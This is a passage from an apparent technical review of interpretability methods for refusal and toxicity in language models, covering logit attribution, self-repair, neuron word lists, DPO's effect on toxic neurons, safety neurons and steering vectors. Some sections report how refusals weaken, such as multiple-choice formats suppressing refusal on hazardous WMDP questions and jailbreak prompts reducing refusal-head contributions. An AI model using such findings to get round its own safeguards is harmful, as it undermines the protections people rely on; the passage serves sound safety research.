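Rushing and Nanda's tentative explanation for repair is easy to extend to refusals, though none of these experiments involved refusals. On this explanation, earlier layers write a signal that some task needs doing, and if the head that usually does it is removed, a later head can still respond to the signal. If the signal amounts to "decline this request", removing one head that writes "Sorry" might only cause a later head to write it instead. Rushing and Nanda also warn that removals put a model into internal states that never occurred in training, so some repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

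### Later layers that erase what earlier ones wrote

Erasure and compensation are easy to confuse, but erasure happens in ordinary runs, while compensation happens after a researcher removes something. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "Sorry", and removing the head leaves that logit unchanged. With erasure, a later layer writes −1 whenever the head writes 1, so the logit is 0 with or without the head. With compensation, a later layer writes 1 only when the head is missing, so the logit is 1 either way. In both cases, attribution gives the head a share of 1 and ablation gives it a total effect of 0. Researchers can tell the two apart by the later layer's share in the intact run, which is −1 with erasure and 0 with compensation.

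In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of later heads erasing an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a small four-layer research model. They tracked how much of one first-layer head's output remained at later points in the residual stream. Nearly all of it survived until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it. When they hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, most of the erasure stopped, so the six heads were responding to that output and not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

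They then wrote prompts to exploit this. One, about something in a cupboard, ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". Attribution credited the early head with favoring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with 300 different samples of unrelated text, its score hardly changed. The head had no information about cupboards. Its usual output happened to line up with the row for "bottom", and later heads removed most of that output anyway. The same swap drastically changed the scores of four other heads that attribution had ranked highly.

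The sum of the shares was still correct here because the erasing heads had negative shares, but the early head's share would be misleading on its own. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding patching, and testing prompts with different correct answers so that accidental alignments average out. Varying the answers works less well for refusals, because the expected token is "I" or "Sorry" on nearly every harmful prompt. Subtracting the average share on harmless prompts, as Weng and colleagues do with their own score, should work better, because a head that writes the same thing on every prompt then scores zero.

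One head in a four-layer model is weak evidence about chat models, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that partial erasure is routine. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors of that dimension would have a similarity of almost exactly 0. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which is good evidence that the opposition is a causal response.

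They didn't study refusal, but newlines were among the tokens with the most corrections, and the Llama 3.1 chat template ends in a newline token, where researchers usually measure refusal. But the corrections were strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so shares from the last few layers, where Weng and colleagues found most of the refusal writing, are less likely to be affected.

### Components that act through the normalization scale

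Everything so far holds $\sigma$ fixed, but in a real run, removing a component also changes the size of the final hidden state, which changes every logit.

Suppose the final state has a value of 3 on the axis that separates "Sorry" from "Sure" and 4 on an axis that no token's row points along, and suppose normalization divides the state by its length, 5. If the rows for "Sorry" and "Sure" differ by 2 along the first axis, their logit difference is (2 × 3)/5 = 1.2. Removing the component that wrote the 4 reduces the length to 3 and raises the difference to 6/3 = 2. Direct logit attribution gives that component a share of zero, even though it had lowered the ratio of the probability of "Sorry" to that of "Sure" from about 7.4 to 3.3.

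*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) shows that models use this route. Some neurons in the final MLP have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. Stolfo and colleagues removed six of these neurons from GPT-2 Small, one at a time, first letting the scale change and then freezing it. For some of the six, the direct effect, measured with the scale frozen, was only a small fraction of the total effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. The researchers also found similar neurons in several other model families, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

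These neurons scale all the logits up or down together, so they mostly change how confident the model is and rarely change which token is most probable. A first-token refusal score could therefore rise or fall while the most probable token stays the same.

The scale also causes some of the self-repair. If $\sigma$ falls to $\sigma'$ when a head is missing, Rushing and Nanda show that a logit $z$ changes by

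$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to be restored, though no later layer compensated for the loss. One rough estimate is that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The offset is proportional to the quantity being measured, which is another reason to use token differences. With a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the change would be −0.45, much closer to the head's real contribution.

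In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error that normalization causes in direct logit attribution. They compared ordinary attribution with a head's direct effect, calculated by removing the head and recomputing the final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, the two differed by 49% of the average effect. The error disappeared when they retrained the model to work without normalization, but nobody has shown how large it is for refusal tokens in the chat models that safety researchers study.

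### A case where attribution and ablation agree

The method can go wrong in many ways, but it works in the following example. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens for moves, one for each way of putting a digit in a cell. The model filled in 98.4% of cells correctly on new puzzles.

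Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a single box or three neighboring columns. Attribution suggested that these heads enforce the rules. The head for a region lowered the logits of moves that would place a digit in a column already containing it, and raised them if the column lacked that digit.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three of these heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many puzzles. The logits of illegal moves rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the head's own region and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in a comparable region that the head didn't specialize in. So the heads suppressed illegal moves where attribution had indicated, and later layers didn't fully compensate when the heads' outputs were replaced.

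The test confirms the sign and location of the effect, but not its exact size. Attribution also suits this setting better than it suits refusal, because every token in this model is a move, so a head that computes which moves are illegal can write its result directly onto the rows for those moves. A chat model has no token for "this request is dangerous". The word "Sorry" often follows from that judgment, but may come several layers after it.

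### Answer letters against refusal words

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) combines attribution and ablation to study refusal. It starts from a problem with safety tests. WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measures what a model knows. Epifantsev and colleagues gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in the original format and as open questions without answer options.

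In the open format, there were some questions that Llama refused in most of ten attempts. In the multiple-choice format, both models almost always answered with a letter, and they chose the right one about as often on questions they usually refused as on the rest. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the tuned lens showed the correct letter's probability jumping between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero. On open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11. "I" was a good refusal token for open questions because it began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies.

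To find the heads responsible for the letters, they decoded each head's output into logits, added up the logits for A, B, C and D, and averaged the total over questions that the model had answered correctly:

$$g(\text{head}) = \text{average of}\ \sum_{y\in\{A,B,C,D\}} u_y\cdot\phi(o_{\text{head}}),$$

where $o_{\text{head}}$ is the vector the head adds. This differs from standard direct logit attribution in two ways. There is no token to subtract, so a head that raises every logit would score well. And the normalization acts on each head's output alone, which removes its size. A head that barely writes anything can score as high as one that writes a hundred times as much in the same direction. The scores are therefore not shares of a logit, though they may still pick out useful heads.

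They then removed the ten highest-scoring heads, roughly in layers 24 to 31, and tested Llama on new questions of the kind it usually refused in the open format. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from 0.007–0.008 to about 0.05. Removing ten random heads from the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the correct letter's probability was much harder to lower, and the probability of "I" stayed near zero.

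Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The ablation shows that these heads support the letters in Llama, but it is weak evidence about refusal, because probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering the letters therefore raises other tokens. Suppose the four letters began with 97.5% of the probability, and removing the heads only lowered their logits by 2.1 each. The correct letter would fall from 0.77 to about 0.65, and "I" would rise from 0.0075 to about 0.05. This matches the reported numbers without any change to the logit of "I". The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out, since removing random heads doesn't lower the letters. A better test would compare "I" with "The", the most common opening of Llama's non-refusals. If both rose by the same factor, the ablation freed up probability for every token that isn't a letter, including those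 that begin refusals.

The heads also come late. By layer 24, the lens had already shown the correct letter for several layers, so these heads may resemble the toy model's MLP, which puts an earlier result into words. "I" also has a probability of only 0.05, far below that of the most probable token, so Llama would normally still answer with a letter.

A measurement that doesn't use tokens gives better evidence for the broader claim. At layer 11, hidden states for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in the open format, but only about 0.035 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. This suggests that the format changes more than the first word of the reply, at least in Llama. In Qwen, the difference was small and noisy.

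### Crediting a refusal direction instead of a word

The same calculation works with any direction in place of a token's row. Arditi and colleagues projected the output of each head and MLP in Qwen 1.8B Chat onto the refusal direction, a method called direct feature attribution. The eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions mostly attended to the instruction itself. Their contributions fell sharply on prompts that got past the model's refusals.

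In the toy model, this change of target reverses the result. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts at a middle layer lies along the harm axis, so the head gets all the credit and the later MLP gets none. The method no longer depends on how the refusal begins. It also avoids the problem with $\sigma$, because a middle-layer hidden state is a plain sum that hasn't gone through the final normalization.

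Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, applied this to four chat models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. Attention layers supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. The MLPs' contributions were more spread out, and some MLPs wrote against the direction. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs contribute most to refusal, but they measured contributions to words at the end of the network, while Siu and colleagues measured contributions to a direction partway through. A model in which attention gathers evidence of harm and later MLPs turn it into "I cannot" would produce both results.

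Siu and colleagues also tested which components matter for behavior. Intervening on 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of intervening on the whole hidden state. These sets contained two to five attention layers and seven to nine MLPs, so the MLPs matter more for behavior than you'd expect from their share of the harmful–harmless difference. Attribution and intervention therefore rank components differently even when the attribution target is a direction.

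Nor does a new target remove the gap between direct and total effects. A head in layer 3 may matter only because a head in layer 9 uses its output. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a way to trace such links backward. What a head writes is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, given by a value matrix $W_V$ followed by an output matrix $W_O$. For a refusal direction $r$, the vector

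$$W_V^{\top}W_O^{\top}\,r$$

is therefore the direction in the head's input that leads it to write along $r$. Adding these vectors over all the heads in a layer gives a new target for the layer before, and so on back through the network. The calculation leaves out the MLPs, whose outputs aren't linear in their inputs, and it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. It couldn't trace "Sorry" back through the toy model's MLP to the head.

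Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents. If it represents harm rather than refusal, a head with a large share may be detecting harm, and the model could still answer.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes safety refusals from knowledge refusals, where the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and scores every head against a direction for each. Most heads scored close to zero on both. Removing the heads specific to knowledge refusals usually weakened the knowledge-refusal signal more than removing random heads did. Removing the shared heads had smaller, less consistent effects and sometimes slightly strengthened the signal. Later layers may have compensated for the removal, or the shared heads may contribute less than their scores suggest. These tests again measured a projection onto a direction, so they don't show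 whether the models' replies changed.

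## Choosing neurons by the words they promote

Direct logit attribution scores what a component wrote during a particular run. For a single MLP neuron, part of that calculation needs no run, because the neuron always writes along the same direction. A researcher can therefore list the words that every neuron's direction promotes, and pick out the neurons that promote swear words or refusals, without giving the model a prompt. However, this doesn't show whether a neuron is active, how strongly, or what later layers do with its output, because those depend on the prompt.

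### From a neuron's weights to a list of words

Each neuron has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. The MLP compares its input $x$ with every input vector and adds up the output vectors in proportion:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i g_i\,v_i,\qquad g_i=f(k_i\cdot x).$$

The number $g_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. (Newer models such as Llama compute $g_i$ as a product of two terms, but the sum has the same form.) Leaving out the final normalization, neuron $i$ adds

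$$g_i\,(u_w\cdot v_i)$$

to the logit of token $w$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call $u_w\cdot v_i$ the static score, because it depends only on weights, and $g_i$ the dynamic coefficient. Sorting the vocabulary by static score gives the list of words that the neuron promotes.

Suppose a neuron's static score for "Sorry" is 0.5. With an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the logit, which makes "Sorry" about 7.4 times as probable relative to a token whose logit it doesn't change. With an activation of −0.1, it makes "Sorry" slightly less probable. The word list is the same in both cases, but when the activation is negative, the neuron suppresses the words at the top and promotes those at the bottom. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) shows an example from an attention layer in GPT-2,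 where one of the most active neurons has a negative coefficient and so suppresses the words it decodes to.

To test whether the lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of randomly chosen neurons. One neuron's list included "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The lists therefore carry real information, but most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern, and the annotators also found some patterns in random vectors.

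Geva and colleagues then used the lists to make GPT-2 less toxic. They spent under five minutes picking ten neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a high value while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. When they instead used ten neurons whose words an automated grader had rated as non-toxic, the share fell only to 52.7%, so the choice of words mattered. The hand-picked neurons also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

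Holding a neuron's activation at a fixed value is a form of steering, because it adds the same vector at every token. The experiment is good evidence that the words a neuron promotes predict the effect of activating it artificially, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses these ten neurons to avoid toxic text.

### Toxic neurons and preference training

Toxicity should be a good case for reading neurons by the words they promote. Text is often toxic because it contains particular words, and many of those words have their own rows in the unembedding.

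Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 98,000 MLP neurons. They trained a probe on the final layer's hidden states to separate toxic comments from others, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. They decoded these neurons only after selecting them, and the top ones promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms.

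As a test, they subtracted one of these output vectors from the last layer's hidden states while the model wrote, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. The drop is only limited evidence that the neuron contributed to the toxicity, because the vector points along the rows for swear words. Subtracting it at the last layer lowers those words' logits whether or not the neuron helped produce them.

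They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of teaching a model which of two replies people prefer. For a preferred continuation $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, DPO minimizes

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)},$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. Lee and colleagues used 24,576 pairs of non-toxic and toxic continuations, and toxicity fell to 0.208.

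DPO barely changed the weights, with every set of parameters keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons still promoted the same words but had become less active. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a learned offset. In their account, tiny changes spread over many neurons in earlier layers add up and shift the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' input vectors, so $k_i\cdot x$ falls. They also found that toxicity could return to its original level without further training, which supports their view that DPO bypasses the capability rather than removing it.

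Lee and colleagues measured the drop in activation, but its role in reducing toxicity is inferred, and their experiments don't show how much of the reduction it accounts for.

### How much the toxic neurons account for

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, directly measured how much of DPO's effect comes from lowering the activations of toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO and recorded every neuron's average activation. Then they set a chosen group of neurons in the pre-DPO model to those averages and left everything else unchanged. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect.

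They chose toxic neurons in two ways. One group held the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe. The other was smaller and held neurons with at least one toxic word among their top ten tokens, according to GPT-4o. The table gives each group's share of DPO's reduction in toxicity on 1,199 prompts. The last column is for a far larger group, about half of all the MLP neurons, which Yang and colleagues chose because DPO had changed their output in the less toxic direction. (Its percentages follow from the toxicity scores that they report.)

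| Model | Neurons with toxic top words | 256 neurons closest to the probe | All neurons that shifted away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% (7 neurons) | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% (3 neurons) | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% (14 neurons) | 16.5% | 117% |

Neurons chosen by the words they promote account for about a fifth of the effect in GPT-2 Medium and almost none of it in the larger models. The 59 neurons chosen in GPT-2 Medium make up well under a thousandth of the total, so this method can find unusually influential neurons even though it misses most of the mechanism.

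The rest comes from small changes in a large number of neurons. In Llama, the average neuron's activation shifted by only 0.66%. But if 200,000 neurons each lowered a swear word's logit by 0.00001, together they would lower it by 2.

Many of these neurons would look harmless in a word list. A neuron writes less toxicity if it points toward the toxic direction and its activation falls, or if it points away and its activation rises. Either kind can start from a positive or a negative activation, which gives four groups. Lee and colleagues had considered only one. Negative activations are common because the activation functions in these models give inactive neurons small negative values. In GPT-2 Medium, 87% of neurons were negative on average. When Yang and colleagues reversed the output vectors of some neurons that pointed away from toxicity, they decoded to swear words. Those words are at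 the bottom of the neurons' ordinary lists, so a search of the top tokens would miss them.

Yang and colleagues selected the neurons in the table's last column for having moved in the helpful direction and left out those that had moved the other way, so it isn't surprising that patching them matched or exceeded DPO in some models. The result shows that the effect is widely spread, but not which neurons matter most. The shares also don't simply add up. In Mistral, patching roughly 71,000 neurons that point toward toxicity, have positive activations and became less toxic produced 1.6% of the reduction, less than patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe. A group's share evidently depends on what else the researchers patch with it.

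Much of Lee and colleagues' account held up. In all four models, DPO left the neurons' output vectors almost unchanged and worked through many small changes. But these changes do not work mainly by keeping a few toxic neurons quiet. Even in the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed that mechanism, it explains at most about a quarter of the effect.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds that DPO's changes are small and spread over many tokens and layers. The paper's own training method concentrates its changes in the deeper layers, almost entirely at the toxic tokens. Small, spread-out changes may therefore be specific to DPO and similar methods, and other safety training could leave neurons that are easier to find.

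*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) questions the division into toxic and non-toxic neurons. Neurons labeled non-toxic produced toxic tokens when their activations were negative, and combinations of their output vectors could rebuild toxic content after the toxic vectors were removed. The labels did predict the effect of strong amplification. In Qwen3, multiplying toxic neurons' positive activations by ten raised toxicity, and doing the same to non-toxic neurons lowered it.

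### Safety neurons that promote ordinary words

Refusing a dangerous request involves more than avoiding bad words, so a study of broader safety training is a harder test. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from activations and looked at the words neurons promote only at the end.

They took Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, trained each to follow instructions, and then used DPO on data about harmless replies. The training method could only rescale activations, so every neuron's output vector stayed exactly the same. They ran the model from before DPO and the model from after it over the same generated text, and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed:

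$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(g_i^{\text{before}}(t)-g_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2},$$

where $t$ runs over the $T$ generated tokens. They called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, safety neurons.

To test the safety neurons, Chen and colleagues had the pre-DPO model write replies to harmful prompts. At every token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far and copied only its safety neurons' activations into the pre-DPO model. A separate model then scored the complete replies for safety. They reported that the replies reached over 90% of the DPO model's safety. As a share of the improvement from DPO, their scores give 81% to 102% on the harmful prompts in BeaverTails and 71% to 82% on those in HarmBench. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

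Decoding ten of the top safety neurons in Llama 2 gave ten lists of promoted tokens, none of them related to safety. One neuron promoted food words such as "sugar", another promoted "and", "with" and "which", and a third promoted closing brackets. A researcher searching for neurons that promote "Sorry" or "illegal" would have missed all ten.

Ten neurons out of 20,000 is a small sample, and others in the set may well promote refusal words. The causal result also applies only to the set as a whole. The neuron that promotes closing brackets may score highly only because the two models format text differently, and nobody has shown that it makes replies safer by itself.

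Another experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a stronger reason not to rely on words. They trained separate models to be helpful, and the neurons that changed most were largely the same ones that had changed most in safety training. They took about 15,000 neurons common to both groups and copied their activations from the helpful model into the safe one. In all three models, replies became more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. The neurons' output vectors were identical in both models, so their word lists were too, and the difference in behavior came entirely from how active the neurons were.

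### Features that recognize a word and features that produce it

Sparse autoencoder features have output directions too, so researchers can decode them into words in the same way. They can also describe a feature by the text that activates it, and the two descriptions may differ in how well they predict what the feature does.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions based on promoted words, for neurons and autoencoder features in four models. Those based on activating text were better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature, while those based on promoted words were generally better at predicting how the model's writing would change when the researchers amplified the feature. Combining the two usually worked best. One feature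 needed both to explain it because it responded to sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Neurons and other features inside MLPs were hard to describe by any method. A judge model had to match each description to one of three sets of amplified text, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. With the best descriptions, the judge chose correctly only 45% to 50% of the time for MLP features, compared with about 66% for residual stream features. Descriptions based on promoted words also did worse in early layers.

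Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for features in Gemma 2 whose decoded words match what the features do. They gave each feature an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among its top 20 decoded words. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable its decoded words became.

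Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, they tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers after that, and in the last third the early pattern reversed. A layer 8 feature decoded cleanly to variants of "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that decoded to "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it at a moderate strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

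The equivalent mistake with refusals would be to find an early feature that decodes to "illegal" and conclude that it makes the model refuse. The feature may only respond to the word "illegal" in the request.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with another team's published scores. In their own runs on an established steering benchmark, filtering gave a smaller but still useful gain, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that activations are a poor guide on their own, because the features whose activations correlate best with a behavior aren't the best ones for steering it.

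### When a neuron's words are good evidence

A clear word list is a good start, and there is a way to measure clarity without asking people to look for patterns. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis, which is high when a neuron scores a few tokens far from the average and leaves the rest close to it:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\left(\frac{z_w-\mu}{s}\right)^4.$$

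Here $z_w=u_w\cdot v_i$ is the static score of token $w$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They tested kurtosis on neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts. Removing these neurons made models worse at writing about those concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

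Most neurons promote several groups of words, and reading further down a neuron's list of top tokens doesn't separate them. When Avrahamy and colleagues repeatedly took a neuron's top tokens, set them aside and took the next ones, the resulting groups did no better than chance at predicting what activates the neuron. Their method, which searches for nearby directions with high kurtosis, did much better. But kurtosis is calculated from the weights alone, so it can't show whether a neuron is active when a model refuses.

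A neuron's word list is good evidence that it raises the probability of those words if the neuron is in a late layer, strongly favors a few related tokens, and has a positive activation on the prompts being studied. Researchers can check the last condition with a single run of the model. To show that the neuron also helps to cause refusals, they have to intervene on it, as with an attention head, and compare the result with random neurons from the same layer. To claim that a group of such neurons explains safety training, they must measure the group's share of the whole effect, as Yang and colleagues did. A list of seemingly unrelated tokens, such as food words or brackets, is little reason to rule out a neuron's role in safety behavior.

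## Steering toward a word and steering toward a behavior

Amplifying a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, and researchers can add any other vector in the same way. To make a model refuse, they could add either a token direction, such as the unembedding row for "Sorry", or a refusal direction. The refusal direction is the average difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. Either vector can make a reply open with refusal words. The size of any further effect depends largely on where in the network they add the vector.

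### Adding a vector just before the output

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $d$, scaled by a number $\alpha$, to the final hidden state. Leaving out the final normalization, the logit of each token $w$ changes by

$$\Delta z_w = \alpha\,(u_w\cdot d).$$

If $d$ is the row for "Sorry", the logit of "Sorry" always rises, by $\alpha\lVert u_{\text{Sorry}}\rVert^2$. The logit of any other token changes by $\alpha$ times the dot product of its row with $d$. For example, suppose the row for "Sorry" has length 1, its dot products with the rows for "sorry" and "Sure" are 0.9 and −0.2, and $\alpha$ is 3. The logits of "Sorry", "sorry" and "Sure" then change by 3, 2.7 and −0.6, which multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Sorry" to that of "Sure" by about 37.

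Adding the row for "Sorry" still raises that word's logit after normalization. RMSNorm discards the length of the hidden state and keeps its direction, and the addition turns the state toward that row. (This is exact if the row includes RMSNorm's learned constants.) As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of "Sorry" rises toward a ceiling, because the original state matters less and the logits approach the ones that $d$ would produce by itself. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the model predicts the words that $d$ decodes to.

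A smaller steering vector can raise a token's logit a lot without making it the top token, if the token starts far behind. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. One sparse autoencoder feature in this model decodes to apologies such as "Sorry" and "Oops". Kazei added the feature's output vector after the last layer in 60 runs, at up to about nine-tenths of the hidden state's length, and no reply began with either word. At the larger dose, 13 of 30 replies began with "There", whose logit the vector raises less but which presumably started closer to the top.

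### How much of a refusal follows from its first word

The same paper's main experiment is close to a pure test of steering toward a word. It concerns knowledge refusals, where the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei did not test whether these refusals share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

Out of 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B refused to answer 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei trained a probe on the last layer to tell the refusals from the wrong answers, then decoded the probe's weight vector as if it were a hidden state. The top ten tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents. Nearly all the model's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the vector decodes to the usual first word of a refusal.

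Kazei then took 30 questions about recent events that the model had answered wrongly and, at the last prompt token, added a version of this direction fitted to such questions. Qwen3-1.7B itself classified each complete reply as a refusal or not, and a blind regrade by a Claude model matched its labels.

| Length of the added vector, relative to the hidden state | Opened with a refusal word | Judged a refusal |
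|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Steering worked every time at the largest dose when measured by the first token, but less than a third of the time when measured by the complete reply. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the steered model began with "As of 2024" but still named the wrong director.

When Kazei forced the reply to begin with "As" without changing the hidden states, 37% of replies were judged refusals. Forcing "No" gave 27%. With 30 questions, neither figure is distinguishable from 30%. This agreement is expected from the architecture, because no later layer or token position uses the last layer's output state. A vector added there can affect the rest of the reply only by changing the first word.

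The one-third figure probably depends on the word. "As of 2024" is a natural way to begin an answer, while "I cannot" rarely is. When Qi and colleagues made base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the models mostly went on to refuse. But steering at the last layer chooses one token at a time, and many continuations are still possible after a first token of "I".

Kazei repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector at layer 19 of 26 so that later layers could respond. Vectors 0.3 and 0.9 times the length of the hidden state turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into responses judged to be refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random vectors. A vector about six times the length of the hidden state raised this to 87%. But an equally large vector in the opposite direction also produced 40% judged refusals, along with some garbled text, so the vector's size may explain part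 of the 87%.

### When later layers respond

If a researcher adds $d$ before layer $\ell$, all the remaining layers receive it as part of their input. For a small $d$, the change in the final hidden state is approximately the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that the Jacobian lens averages, multiplied by $d$. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, that matrix equals the identity plus a matrix $R_\ell$ that describes how the remaining layers respond. Leaving out normalization again,

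$$\Delta z_w \approx u_w\cdot d \;+\; u_w\cdot R_\ell\,d.$$

The first term is the vector's direct effect, the only part that decoding $d$ can show. The second term is the vector's effect through later layers. It is zero if the vector is added after the last layer, but if 20 layers remain, it can be much larger than the first term or have the opposite sign.

The toy model used earlier to explain direct logit attribution is an extreme case. It has a "harm" axis that no token's row points along, and a late MLP that turns any harm above 1 into support for "Sorry". On a harmless request, adding 2 along the harm axis before the MLP raises the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" from 0 to 6, although the added vector itself favors no word. Adding the same vector after the MLP leaves the difference at 0. Conversely, an early push along the row for "Sorry" may fade, since Patrawala and colleagues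 found that layers routinely oppose part of what the previous layer wrote.

Arditi and colleagues added their refusal directions at a middle layer and at every token position, so later layers could respond to them at each word of the request and the reply. This gives a refusal direction many more ways to affect behavior than a vector that only sets the first token, so the words it decodes to may not describe its effect.

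### Vectors that measure and vectors that change

Even with no layers left to run, the best vector for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, attributes this distinction to Park, Choe and Veitch. They describe one kind of representation for measuring a concept, as a probe does, and another for changing it by adding a vector. They also define the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles between vectors that unifies the two.

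A two-dimensional example shows why the direction that measures a logit difference can differ from the direction that changes only that difference. Suppose the unembedding row for "Sorry" minus the row for "Sure" is (1, 0), and the row for a formal greeting minus the row for a casual one is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of (1, 0) with the final hidden state gives the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure", so (1, 0) measures the model's leaning toward refusal. But adding (1, 0) to the state raises the formal greeting's logit relative to the casual one's by 0.6, as well as raising the refusal difference by 1. To raise the refusal difference by 1 without changing the greeting difference, a researcher has to add (1, −0.75), which is about 37 degrees from (1, 0).

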